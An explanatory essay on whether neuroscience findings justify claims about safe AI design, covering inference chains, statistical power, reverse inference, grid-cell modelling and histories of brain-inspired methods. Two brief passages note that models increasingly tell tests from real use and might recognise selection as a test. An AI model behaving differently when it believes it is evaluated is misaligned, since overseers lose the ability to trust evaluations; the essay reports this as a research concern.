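# When neuroscience findings support claims about safe AI design

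## What does an argument from the brain to safe AI claim?

Researchers have exchanged ideas between neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1940s, when they first built mathematical models of the neuron and asked what networks of them could compute. Most of this work has aimed to make machines see, plan or learn better. In a smaller and more recent literature on safety, researchers argue that engineers can use facts about the brain to build AI that does less harm. They argue, for example, that AI needs a counterpart to the neurons that suppress other neurons, that systems organised around prediction are safer, or that engineers can copy empathy from neural circuits.

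A brain-to-AI inference uses a finding about nervous systems to support a claim about how an AI system behaves or how engineers should build one. When the inference concerns safety, the claim is about a safety property, which is a feature that lowers the risk of harm, such as honesty, resistance to being fooled, or acceptance of correction.

### Neural networks and how they learn

Nearly all leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. Biological neurons "loosely inspired" the units of these networks, in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Each unit does a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

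y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a network that handles images, early layers tend to detect edges and later layers to detect whole faces. The architecture is the fixed plan of parts and connections, and the weights are what the network learns.

To train a network, developers choose a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong an output is. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts every weight to lower the score. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives rewards, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time in each situation. A large language model (LLM) is a network that developers first train to predict missing or upcoming words in vast amounts of text. They usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and can act as an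 agent, using software on someone's behalf. Developers could build a lesson from the brain into such a system's architecture, loss function, learning rule or training data.

### Marr's three levels

A brain and a computer chip have almost no physical parts in common, so anyone comparing them has to specify how they are alike. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose 1982 book distinguished three levels of analysis. The notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lay out his everyday example, a cash register, in three lines.

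At the computational level, the cash register does addition, which suits the job because a free item leaves the bill unchanged and the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level, it adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that the choice of notation (Arabic, Roman or binary) also belongs at this level. At the implementation level, the register consists of wires and transistors. A shopkeeper adding with a pencil matches the register at the computational level and perhaps at the algorithmic level, but not at the implementation level.

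Researchers disagree about which level engineers should borrow from. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), writing at the AI company DeepMind in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, want engineers to borrow the brain's goals and algorithms, and regard the physical details as less relevant. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, argue more cautiously that it is hard to forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety, so relying heavily on goals or algorithms alone may miss the details that make people robust. The finding that the brain solves a certain problem is easy to apply to a machine but gives engineers little guidance on what to build. A wiring diagram specifies exactly what to build, but much of that detail may matter only to living cells.

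### The four links

Whatever the level, a brain-to-AI inference about safety needs four things to hold:

1. The finding is true.
2. Researchers have read it correctly as a computation: they know what the activity does with information.
3. That computation produces the safety property in people or animals.
4. It would also produce the safety property in the artificial system.

In an invented case, a laboratory reports that a cluster of cells in the rat brain fires whenever the animal encounters a food it has never tasted, and that rats nibble such food before eating it. An engineer proposes giving an AI office assistant a "novelty unit" modelled on the cluster, so that the assistant will act cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

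The finding may be false, and a second laboratory that repeats the experiment may see no such firing. Or the cells may fire without signaling novelty, because the new foods also smelled stronger and the cells respond to strong smells. If the cells do signal novelty, something else may still cause the nibbling, which researchers can test by silencing the cells and seeing whether the rats start to gulp. Even if they do, the same caution may not work for the assistant. Nibbling protects a rat because a little poison makes it only a little ill, but an assistant has no similarly small way to try deleting a customer's records. Training could also undo the unit. If the assistant earns more reward by finishing fast, training will adjust its weights until the novelty signal no longer slows it down.

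Neuroscientists can sometimes infer a computation from neural recordings with confidence. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a brainstem network that receives signals for how fast the eyes should move and outputs signals for where they should point. Position is the integral of velocity over time, so theorists concluded that the network integrates. This inference was safe because physics had already established the relation between velocity and position. Marr expected such outside constraints to be obvious in every case, which Bechtel and Shagrir consider too optimistic. It is hard to see what outside constraint would support a similar inference about restraint or honesty.

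The uncertainty also compounds across the links. Someone who gives each of the four links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 70% each, the figure is about 24%. If a link fails, the novelty unit might still make the assistant more careful for reasons unrelated to rats, but the rat findings would give no grounds for expecting it.

### Four uses of neuroscience

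How much of the chain an argument needs depends on what the neuroscience is for.

An argument from the brain needs the least support when it only suggests ideas to test. Hassabis and colleagues argue that the space of possible designs for general intelligence is vast and that workable ones are probably sparse in it, so the brain, as the one working example, is worth studying closely. One of their cases is dropout, a training technique that uses only a random subset of units on each example. The random firing of real neurons motivated it, and researchers could test it without first establishing four links. Hassabis and colleagues write that "what works is ultimately all that matters". An experiment can test whether such an idea works by comparing the altered network with a matched baseline, an ordinary system of the same size with the same data and computation.

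Once that comparison exists, the idea's origin is no longer evidence for or against it. For example, people disagree about where the transformer, the architecture behind most current LLMs, came from, but it handles text equally well whoever is right. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) trace its attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of an input, to a principle of the cortex. Yet Anthony Zador, that paper's first author, had said in an interview with Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers are "almost a counter-example" to the successes of brain-inspired AI. Biological origin can still matter where nobody has measured yet, for example in guessing how a design will behave in much larger systems.

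A design recommendation needs more support, because someone has to spend money or accept a constraint before the results are known. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends that developers add actions, compositional structure (wholes made of reusable parts) and episodic memory (memory for particular events) to large models, partly for safety. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, discusses how one might transplant human social drives into the source code of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Such recommendations need all four links, or a direct test of the safety property in the kind of system at issue. That test is often impractical, because the failures people fear may be rare or may appear only in systems more capable than today's. Models have also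 become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Safety arguments therefore depend on the chain much more than capability arguments do.

Byrnes also uses neuroscience to make a forecast. On the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Byrnes described starting from the question of what happens if future AGI's algorithms work like the brain's. A forecast need not recommend building brain-like AGI, which could be alarming. It does need engineering evidence that developers will arrive at the brain's algorithms, either by imitating the brain or because few other solutions exist. Experiments on present-day LLMs provide only weak evidence about that.

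Neuroscience can also provide methods for studying AI. Neuroscientists have long recorded from, stimulated and disabled parts of networks they did not design. Researchers can apply these methods to an AI model without assuming that it resembles a brain. The methods must produce accurate findings about the model, which is easier to check than in an animal because researchers can read every weight and rerun the network with one component removed.

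### The case for looking to the brain

Mineault and colleagues make the general case in a roadmap of about a hundred pages, written for neuroscientists and funders of AI safety. Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they also cooperate, cope with new situations, explore without too much damage, and understand what a speaker means. These abilities come partly from the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. On this account, evolution built constraints on behaviour into the brain so that people could live in societies, and engineers who understood those constraints might reproduce them.

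An argument from the brain to safe AI gives a reason to think that some computation in the brain contributes to safe conduct. It doesn't show which computation does, or how much of that conduct is due to factors outside the brain. For example, people may behave safely partly because they grow up among others of roughly equal strength who can punish them, and an AI system may not develop under those conditions.

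The roadmap sorts its proposals by aim. One aim is robustness, which means coping with unexpected or hostile inputs. Another is specification, which means getting a system to do what people mean rather than what they literally asked for. A third is assurance, which means being able to check that the system works as intended. Some proposals aim instead to simulate a mind, including its safety-relevant properties. The first version had seven proposals, and a later version, which Zador co-wrote, added the evolutionary curriculum.

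| Proposal | What researchers would do | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Build models that reproduce the responses of sensory systems, find out what makes them robust, and put that into AI | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Train models on brain activity and behaviour, then run them in virtual bodies and environments | Simulation |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate brains from maps of their wiring and recordings of their activity | Simulation |
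| Better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing models of thought as reasoning with probabilities | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tuning on brain data | Train AI further so that its internal representations come closer to human ones | Specification, robustness |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Set AI agents tasks in roughly the order in which evolution set them for animals | Specification |
| Inferring the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain optimises and what it rewards, and reuse the desirable parts | Specification |
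| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Use the methods of brain research to find out how AI models work inside | Assurance |

Most of these proposals are plans to find the missing links. Few argue from an established finding to a design. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals as embryonic, with a literature of white papers, blog posts and short talks.

They also acknowledge problems with using humans as the model. Humans wage war, reason with systematic biases and favour their own family, party and race. Copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would not solve this, because a copy that had different experiences might turn out differently, as identical twins do. They therefore propose copying only the robustness of human perception and the capacity to cooperate and to model other minds.

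Selective copying requires knowing which computation produces which trait and whether the good traits can be separated from the bad. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of the roadmap's authors acknowledges how little of this is known. The poorly understood matters listed there include how people balance competing rewards, how they simulate other minds in order to cooperate, and why they withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. These are almost exactly the traits that selective copying is meant to reproduce.

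Brain recording capacity also grows much more slowly than AI computing power. According to the roadmap, recording capacity doubles every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging, while the computing power that goes into AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. In the time electrode capacity takes to double, AI computing therefore grows from about 75-fold to more than a thousandfold. Researchers have also not yet identified the brain's loss functions by comparing networks with brains. Scores for how well vision models match recordings from the visual system had stayed flat for six years when Mineault and colleagues plotted them. They acknowledge that the field lacks a good theory of when and why borrowing from the brain makes AI safer, so the inference from animals to machines lacks general support. The roadmap still makes a fairly good argument for funding research, but a much weaker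 one for preferring any particular design today.

### Social instincts and domestication

Zador has a more specific hope. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop on neuroscience and AI held in August 2025, includes signed statements by participants. In one, Zador points out that animals living in groups help one another, sometimes with no gain to themselves, and that people drew on these social instincts when they domesticated some of these animals. Zador writes that the instincts "could be used as inspiration for how to achieve AI alignment", which means getting AI systems to act on the goals and values people intend. Read literally, this is an idea to test and needs no chain of links.

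The later version of the roadmap goes further and proposes "AI domestication". It argues that dogs read human social cues well because the two species share neural circuits for social life and emotion. On this argument, AI agents that developed through similar stages (first movement, then combined senses, predators and prey, cooperation, and finally tools) would be more likely to share basic behaviours and values with people, and so would be easier to align.

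Mineault and colleagues support the idea of stages with a small calculation that treats the search for a good set of weights as a walk down a branching tree, with a choice of left or right at each step. Twenty choices make 2²⁰ paths, about a million. Four known waypoints divide the walk into five stretches of four choices, each with 2⁴ = 16 paths, so the search covers at most 5 × 16 = 80. The arithmetic is right, but the method works only if somebody knows the waypoints and can tell when the system has reached one. The calculation also covers only how quickly a search finds its target, not whether the target is safe, and a curriculum that includes predators and competitors could teach other things besides cooperation.

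The dog example has the same gap. Domestication worked on animals that already had the social circuits, while the proposal requires building them in software. Breeders also controlled the animals' food and offspring over many generations and could keep the tamer ones. The comparison holds to the extent that developers also choose which models to keep, but a model might recognise the selection as a test, which breeders did not have to worry about with dogs.

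## How far can the neuroscience findings be trusted?

An engineer who borrows a finding about the brain usually trusts that the finding is true and that neuroscientists have interpreted it correctly. How reasonable that trust is depends a good deal on the kind of study behind the finding.

### Small studies

The best-known warning concerns statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. Most scientists regard 80% as adequate. In *Power failure*, Button, Munafò and colleagues (2013) examined the 49 neuroscience meta-analyses published in 2011, which pooled 730 studies. They treated each pooled effect as the true one and calculated a typical study's chance of detecting it. The median was 21%.

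Munafò accepted as fair the criticism that most of these meta-analyses concerned genes or treatments. The team therefore checked two other kinds of experiment, Yong (2013) reported in *Neuroscience Cannae Do It Cap'n, It Doesn't Have the Power*. In 461 studies of brain volume in people with mental health conditions, median power was 8%. In 40 studies of rats in mazes, it was between 18% and 31%.

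Low power does more than hide real effects. In a small study only a lucky overestimate is large enough to count as statistically significant, so the effects that reach print tend to be exaggerated. A significant result is also less likely to be true. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the formula:

chance that a significant result is true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

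Here R is the odds, before the study, that the effect is real, and α is the rate of false alarms when it isn't, usually 5%. Suppose one in five of the effects researchers test is real, so R is 1/4. A significant result then has an 80% chance of being true if the study has 80% power, and a 51% chance if it has 21% power.

Two reanalyses give less cause for pessimism. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) calculated statistical power separately for each of the 730 studies and found that they fell into several quite different groups, which the single median did not show.

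| Type of study | Number of studies | Median power |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate genes | 234 | 11% |
| Treatment trials | 145 | 20% |
| Brain imaging | 65 | 32% |
| Neurochemistry | 50 | 47% |
| Psychology | 198 | 50% |
| Miscellaneous | 38 | 57% |

Candidate-gene studies, which test whether one chosen gene affects a trait, made up almost a third of the sample and lowered the median. But no group reached 80%, and Nord and colleagues regard their figures as upper limits because journals' preference for positive results probably inflated the pooled effects.

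The second reanalysis, a blog post titled *Power Failure Revisited*, disputes the inference from low power to false findings. The formula needs the power of studies whose effects are real, but the 21% also covers studies of effects that may not exist. In the example above, only about 8% of all studies would reach significance, whereas Button and colleagues' own calculations implied 35% (254 of 730). False alarms would make up the largest possible share of that 35% if every study of a real effect reached significance. In that case, about 68% of the tested effects would be unreal, 5% of those would give false alarms, and false alarms would make up roughly a tenth of the significant results. A fuller statistical model in the same post puts the share at 13%, with an upper limit of 20%. It also predicts that only 54% of the significant results would be significant again in exact repeats of the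 studies.

Any inflation in the pooled effects carries over into that calculation, and meta-analyses are not a representative sample of the literature. Taken at face value, the calculation means that a significant finding from this literature is probably true, probably smaller than reported, and about as likely as not to replicate in a study of the same size. The odds may be worse in cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour and is the field that safety arguments mostly draw on. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, a survey of 3,801 articles, found that cognitive neuroscience studies had about a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, compared with 60% for psychology studies. *Correction* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2021) raised the survey's overall median power from 44% to 46% for medium-sized effects and from 73% to 78% for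 large ones.

### Differences between people

Some claims about the brain link differences between people's brains to differences in their traits. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues tested such claims on three datasets with about 50,000 people in total (*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, 2022). The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants.

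"Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals" (Marek et al., 2022) begins with data from 3,928 children aged 9 and 10. It correlates two brain measures with 41 other measures, including cognitive ability and mental health. The brain measures were the thickness of the cortex and functional connectivity, which is the degree to which activity in two regions rises and falls together while a person rests in the scanner. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.01 and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest that held up in a second sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people.

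With 25 participants, chance alone can move an estimated correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so two laboratories can reach opposite conclusions. Marek and colleagues simulated such laboratories by drawing many samples from the data. About 5% of significant associations remained significant in a second sample of the same size when the samples had fewer than 500 people, compared with 25% when they had nearly 2,000. Stricter significance thresholds made replication less likely, because only the most exaggerated correlations could pass them.

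Combining many brain measures into one prediction works better. The best such prediction of a cognitive score reached 0.39, and the argument since then has mostly been about how many people this method needs. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that Marek's team had tested their models on the same people they had fitted them to, which always makes a model look more accurate than it is. They split the data properly, used a different algorithm, and got replicable results with 75 to 500 people for five of six characteristics. They warn against generalising from this, since the data were unusually good and came from young adults in a single scanner. The sixth was inhibition, tested by asking people to ignore distracting symbols while responding to the one in the middle. That test is known to be unreliable, so proposals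 to copy self-control from brain data warrant caution.

Both sides agree that single-feature comparisons need very large samples, but that small studies can be sound when researchers change something and watch the same people respond. "Damage to this region makes people reckless" is therefore a much safer starting point than "reckless people have a thinner cortex here".

### From brain activity to a mental process

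The region reported to be active when people turn down a chance to cheat is also active in other researchers' tests of self-control. Even if the finding is true, this overlap doesn't show that honest people are restraining themselves, or that an honest machine needs a restraint module.

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, named the step from brain activity to a mental process reverse inference. Experiments normally show that a region is active when a certain process is at work. Inferring the process from the activity is not logically valid, because other processes may activate the region too. Poldrack's examples include a study of rats that found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when mothers suckled their pups than when the mothers received cocaine. The experimenters concluded that suckling was more rewarding than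 cocaine.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of tasks that use a process and in 40% of tasks that don't. Seeing the activity doubles the odds that the process is involved, because 80% is twice 40%. If a researcher thought beforehand that the process was as likely as not to be involved, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If the researcher started at 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of only 33%, so the process is still probably absent.

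These invented numbers are close to a real case. Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8%). Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that language is involved by about 2.3, which raises a 50% probability to 69%. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. Shrinking the search area from a 20-millimetre cube to a 4-millimetre one raised the factor to 4.5. Enlarging it to 40 millimetres lowered the factor to 1.7, and many published claims concern large regions.

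In a study of moral judgment, a topic with some bearing on safety, Greene and colleagues scanned people while they considered dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. They took activity in certain brain regions as a sign that emotion was involved. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* presents the objection that those regions take part in many processes, so their activity hardly tests the theory. Poldrack is less critical of the study because it didn't rely on the scans alone. People took longer to approve of harming someone in person than to disapprove, while in impersonal dilemmas they took longer to disapprove. If the delay in approving of personal harm reflects emotional conflict, it makes emotion a more likely factor even before anyone looks at the scans. Mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same,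 can be similarly over-interpreted as cells for empathy.

In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani regard reverse inference as a legitimate way to find hypotheses worth testing, which they distinguish from using it to justify a conclusion. Other researchers have tried to make it better at justifying conclusions. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes a statistical model that learns from many studies to predict the mental process from the whole pattern of brain activity, so a region that responds to almost everything has little influence on the prediction. This helps identify which process is at work, but an engineer also needs to know how that process works, which a label such as "self-control" doesn't explain.

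### When a network resembles the brain

To find out how a process works, researchers often train an artificial network on a task and compare it with the brain. The internal activity of LLMs, for example, partly matches brain recordings from people following speech. Such a match can suggest that the network and the brain work alike.

If a network works as the brain does, its activity should resemble the brain's, but similar activity can have other causes. Inferring a shared mechanism from similar activity therefore has the same weakness as reverse inference. For example, a network that recognises objects by their texture may predict brain responses that depend on shape, because texture and shape go together in most photographs. A match is informative to the extent that networks that work differently would fail to match.

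The dispute over grid cells shows how hard this can be to establish. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places in a room as an animal moves around, and those places form a regular hexagonal lattice. The cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts.

Neuroscientists largely agree that grid cells are for path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why a shifted lattice suits this job. If every location had its own cell, roughly as with place cells in the hippocampus, updating would be easy, since the active cell plus a step north determines the next cell. But a large territory would need a huge number of cells. Cells that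 fire at several irregular places can cover more ground in combination, but the animal has to learn a separate rule for every combination. In a grid module, one step north always leads from a given cell to the same next cell, wherever the animal is. Several modules with different spacings together specify the location.

Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to path-integrate and found units with grid-like activity. Nobody had built the grid pattern into the network, so the task itself seemed to require it. But in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained networks with many architectures and settings and found that they could learn to path-integrate without developing grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended on particular choices by the modellers.

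In an influential family of these models, whether grids appeared depended mainly on the shape the modellers chose for the activity of simulated place cells, which they trained their networks to reproduce. Grids appeared when each cell had a bump of activity around its preferred spot and a ring of reduced activity around the bump, but not when it had the bump alone, which fits real place cells better. Dorrell and Whittington explain that the ring gives the simulated activity as a whole a dominant spacing, so a network that reproduces it efficiently will mostly encode that spacing. In their account, a ban on negative firing rates then turns a square lattice into a hexagonal one.

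Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed the theory of these models, published a reply, and two more rebuttals followed. The defenders make a fair point that their theory specifies which targets produce grids and which don't, so it predicts many of the failures the critics reported. Dorrell and Whittington also don't think sensitivity to settings rules the models out, since the brain could use the settings that work. They object more strongly to the surrounding ring, for which there is no evidence in animals.

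They think the wider literature has nonetheless converged on the finding that models produce several modules of correctly aligned grid cells if they combine path integration, a rich code for position, and biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues themselves published a trained network with several grid modules in 2023, so the critics evidently weren't opposed to the method. The layout of some related cells, which respond to both location and direction of travel, is still unexplained.

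Two further results limit what anyone can conclude from grid-like activity in a neural network. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found such activity in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as a sign that the code is widely useful, but it also means that grid-like activity is weak evidence of which task produced it. Schøyen, Lepperød and colleagues (2023) removed units from a path-integrating network and found that it depended on another kind of unit and could work without the most grid-like ones. A pattern of activity that has a function in an animal can apparently be a by-product in a network.

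### Evidence from intervention

Neuroscientists are confident about what grid cells do in animals mainly because they have interfered with the cells. Damage to the region that contains them impairs path integration, though it also destroys many other cells. Mice with genes linked to Alzheimer's disease have disrupted grid cells and navigate badly, but the disease has other effects that could explain the poor navigation. The most precise experiment that Dorrell and Whittington describe removed one type of receptor from the region. This disrupted the grid cells and impaired path integration, but left other cells that respond to location intact.

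A second kind of evidence supports the same reading. Theorists had proposed a circuit that could path-integrate, in which cells tuned to a direction of travel push activity from one grid cell to its neighbour. Researchers later estimated the real connections between cells from the timing of their firing and found the shifted pattern that the model requires. Other work has confirmed that fruit flies have a simpler version of the circuit, which tracks the direction the fly is facing.

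The most secure findings for an inference from brains to AI combine three kinds of evidence: a selective intervention changes behaviour, independent laboratories get compatible results, and a model of the circuit predicts something that researchers then measure. An intervention alone is weaker evidence. Many animal experiments are small, as the rat-maze figures show, so a single one may not replicate. Removing part of a brain can also show that the part is necessary without showing what it computes. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this problem by applying neuroscience methods to a microprocessor.

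For a safety property, comparable evidence might be a circuit whose disruption makes animals reckless while leaving their appetite, movement and perception intact. Other laboratories would need to repeat the result, and researchers would need to know what the circuit does with its inputs. Path integration and the eye-movement network were easy to check against physical measurements, but caution is not easy to check this way, and honesty in the human sense can't be studied in rats at all.

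### The appeal of brain language

Readers may also find an argument convincing because it mentions the brain. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* by giving people short explanations of psychological phenomena. Some explanations were good, and others merely restated what they were meant to explain. Half of each kind also contained neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. People without advanced training preferred the explanations that contained neuroscience. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the added material mostly translated the description of the phenomenon into the vocabulary of the brain.

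The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of the test in which undergraduates gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the superfluous neuroscience. A related claim, that pictures of brains make scientific reports more credible, has replicated less well. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several further studies that failed to reproduce the original result by McCabe and Castel, and describes the findings on jurors as divided.

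The bias is probably real for some readers and some texts, but it is too unreliable to explain why any particular person believes in brain-inspired safety. The design of the original experiment suggests a simple check, which is to remove the neuroscience from a claim and see what explanation is left. For example, someone might write that an AI agent will avoid rash actions because it has an artificial prefrontal cortex, which inhibits impulsive responses. Without the anatomy, the claim is that the agent will avoid rash actions because it has a part that stops rash actions. This is circular, like explanations used in the experiment, and it leaves out how the part would recognise a rash action.

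## Has the brain been a good guide to building capable AI?

Even a well-established finding about the brain is useful to an engineer only if it improves a machine. Most of the evidence on whether such findings help comes from work on capability, where people credit neuroscience with several of the methods behind modern AI. Neuroscience deserves credit for a method if the finding came before the method and changed its design, and if the part taken from biology made it work.

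The well-known cases are a biased sample. Bavaresco points out in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* that people hear about the brain-inspired ideas that succeeded, while far more never leave the laboratory. Training even a simple model also takes so much debugging and tuning that it is hard to tell whether the borrowed idea or an implementation detail made the difference. The cases can therefore show what neuroscience contributed to some successes, but not how often borrowing from the brain succeeds.

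### Convolutional networks

In 1959 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to light in one small part of the visual field. They later called these cells "simple" and described "complex" cells, which respond to similar features but tolerate small shifts in position. They proposed a hierarchy in which simple cells feed complex ones.

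In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned this hierarchy into a network that recognises patterns. One layer of units detects features. Each unit in the next layer responds if any of several neighbouring detectors for the same feature is active, so it still responds when a small shift in the image activates a different detector. Fukushima repeated this pair of layers several times, so that the last units responded to a whole shape wherever it appeared.

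For this to work, all the detectors for one feature must have the same weights but apply them at different positions. Fukushima's algorithm ensured this by picking the most active detector and giving the other detectors for that feature the same weight change. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses follow such a rule, and that the original hierarchy didn't hold because some signals reach complex cells directly.

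Hubel and Wiesel's data counted against the idea that the detectors are identical. Gershman (2024) recounts in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that their 1959 paper described simple cells with differently shaped receptive fields (the areas to which they respond). The fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, a wide range given that the sharp centre of vision covers about 1 degree. In 1974, Hubel and Wiesel showed that the fields get larger towards the edge of vision.

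Yet the identical detectors made these networks practical. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network to read digits from postal codes. They justified shared weights by the task, arguing that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, and that a network with fewer adjustable numbers is more likely to generalise from limited data. One group of 576 units needed only 26 weights, instead of the 14,976 (576 × 26) it would have needed without sharing. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights, and it misread 3.4% of the test digits. They compared their design to the neocognitron, but trained it with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

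LeCun had already compared several designs in *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989), using 320 digits for training and 160 for testing. A standard network with one hidden layer got 87% right. Connecting each unit only to a small patch of the image, as in the visual cortex, gave 88.5%, a difference of two or three test digits. Sharing weights in one layer gave 94%, and in two layers 98.4%. The small patches also had a source outside biology. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio trace the idea to the perceptron, a trainable network of the early 1960s, which appeared at almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's work.

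The visual cortex thus contributed the alternation of detecting features and tolerating shifts to the design, but the ingredient that helped most in Le Cun's comparison departed from the cortex. The artificial neuron has a similar history. The science historian Matthew Cobb, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), calls Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 framework "complete rubbish", although it laid the groundwork for today's networks.

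### Experience replay

An agent that learns from each experience once and then discards it wastes data. Consecutive experiences also tend to be alike, so training can skew the agent's weights towards its most recent experiences. With experience replay, the agent stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them.

DeepMind used this method in 2013 for a system that learned to play Atari games. In the magazine Asterisk, the researcher Adam Marblestone describes the system as partly a digital echo of hippocampal replay, in which the brain rehearses past experience. But the method is older than the best-known evidence for hippocampal replay. Long-Ji Lin published it in 1992 as a way for learning agents to reuse experiences that are rare or hard to obtain. Wilson and McNaughton's study appeared in 1994 and found that place cells that had fired together while a rat explored also tended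 to fire together when it slept afterward.

There was related work in biology before 1992. David Marr proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus stores experiences and later passes them to the cortex, and Pavlides and Winson reported in 1989 that cells active during waking fired more in later sleep. But Lin argued for replay as a way to learn efficiently, and DeepMind credited Lin for the technique in its 2013 paper. DeepMind called the technique "biologically inspired" in the longer version it published in *Nature* in 2015.

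In the 2015 experiments, the full system averaged about 317 points in the game Breakout, but only about 10 when the researchers removed replay. Replay helped partly because it selected past experiences at random, which broke up runs of similar ones. Hippocampal replay often preserves the order of events, so the engineered version differs from the biological one in a way that matters to its success.

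Neuroscience may still have encouraged DeepMind to revive an old method. DeepMind cited a theory that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly published in 1995. They argued that the brain needs a fast memory to replay experiences to a slower learner, because learning new things too quickly would overwrite old knowledge. But their argument relied heavily on the observation that artificial networks forget in this way, so the theory was itself partly based on an engineering problem.

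### Elastic weight consolidation

Training a neural network on a second task often destroys its ability to do the first. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with a method that is a better example of useful borrowing from the brain. The researchers started from experiments in which some of the synapses in mice grew larger and stronger as the mice learned a skill. These synapses persisted while the mice learned other things, and erasing them made the mice forget the skill.

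The corresponding method, elastic weight consolidation, makes important weights harder to change. After a network has learned task A, its loss while learning task B is

loss = loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ\* is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Fᵢ estimates how strongly performance on A depends on that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 1 from θᵢ\* adds 5 to the loss if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.05 if Fᵢ is 0.1. Training on B therefore mostly changes the weights that matter little for A.

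The neuroscience came first and suggested the central idea of protecting some connections more than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested that idea against a version that protected all weights equally, and that version struggled to learn new tasks. This is close to what Hassabis and colleagues mean when they call any biological computation that proves critical to a cognitive function an excellent candidate for AI. Hassabis and Kumaran helped to develop the method. But the formula itself comes from statistics. It follows from Bayes' rule if you treat what the network learned from task A as prior knowledge for task B and approximate that knowledge with a bell curve. The mouse experiments gave no way to calculate Fᵢ.

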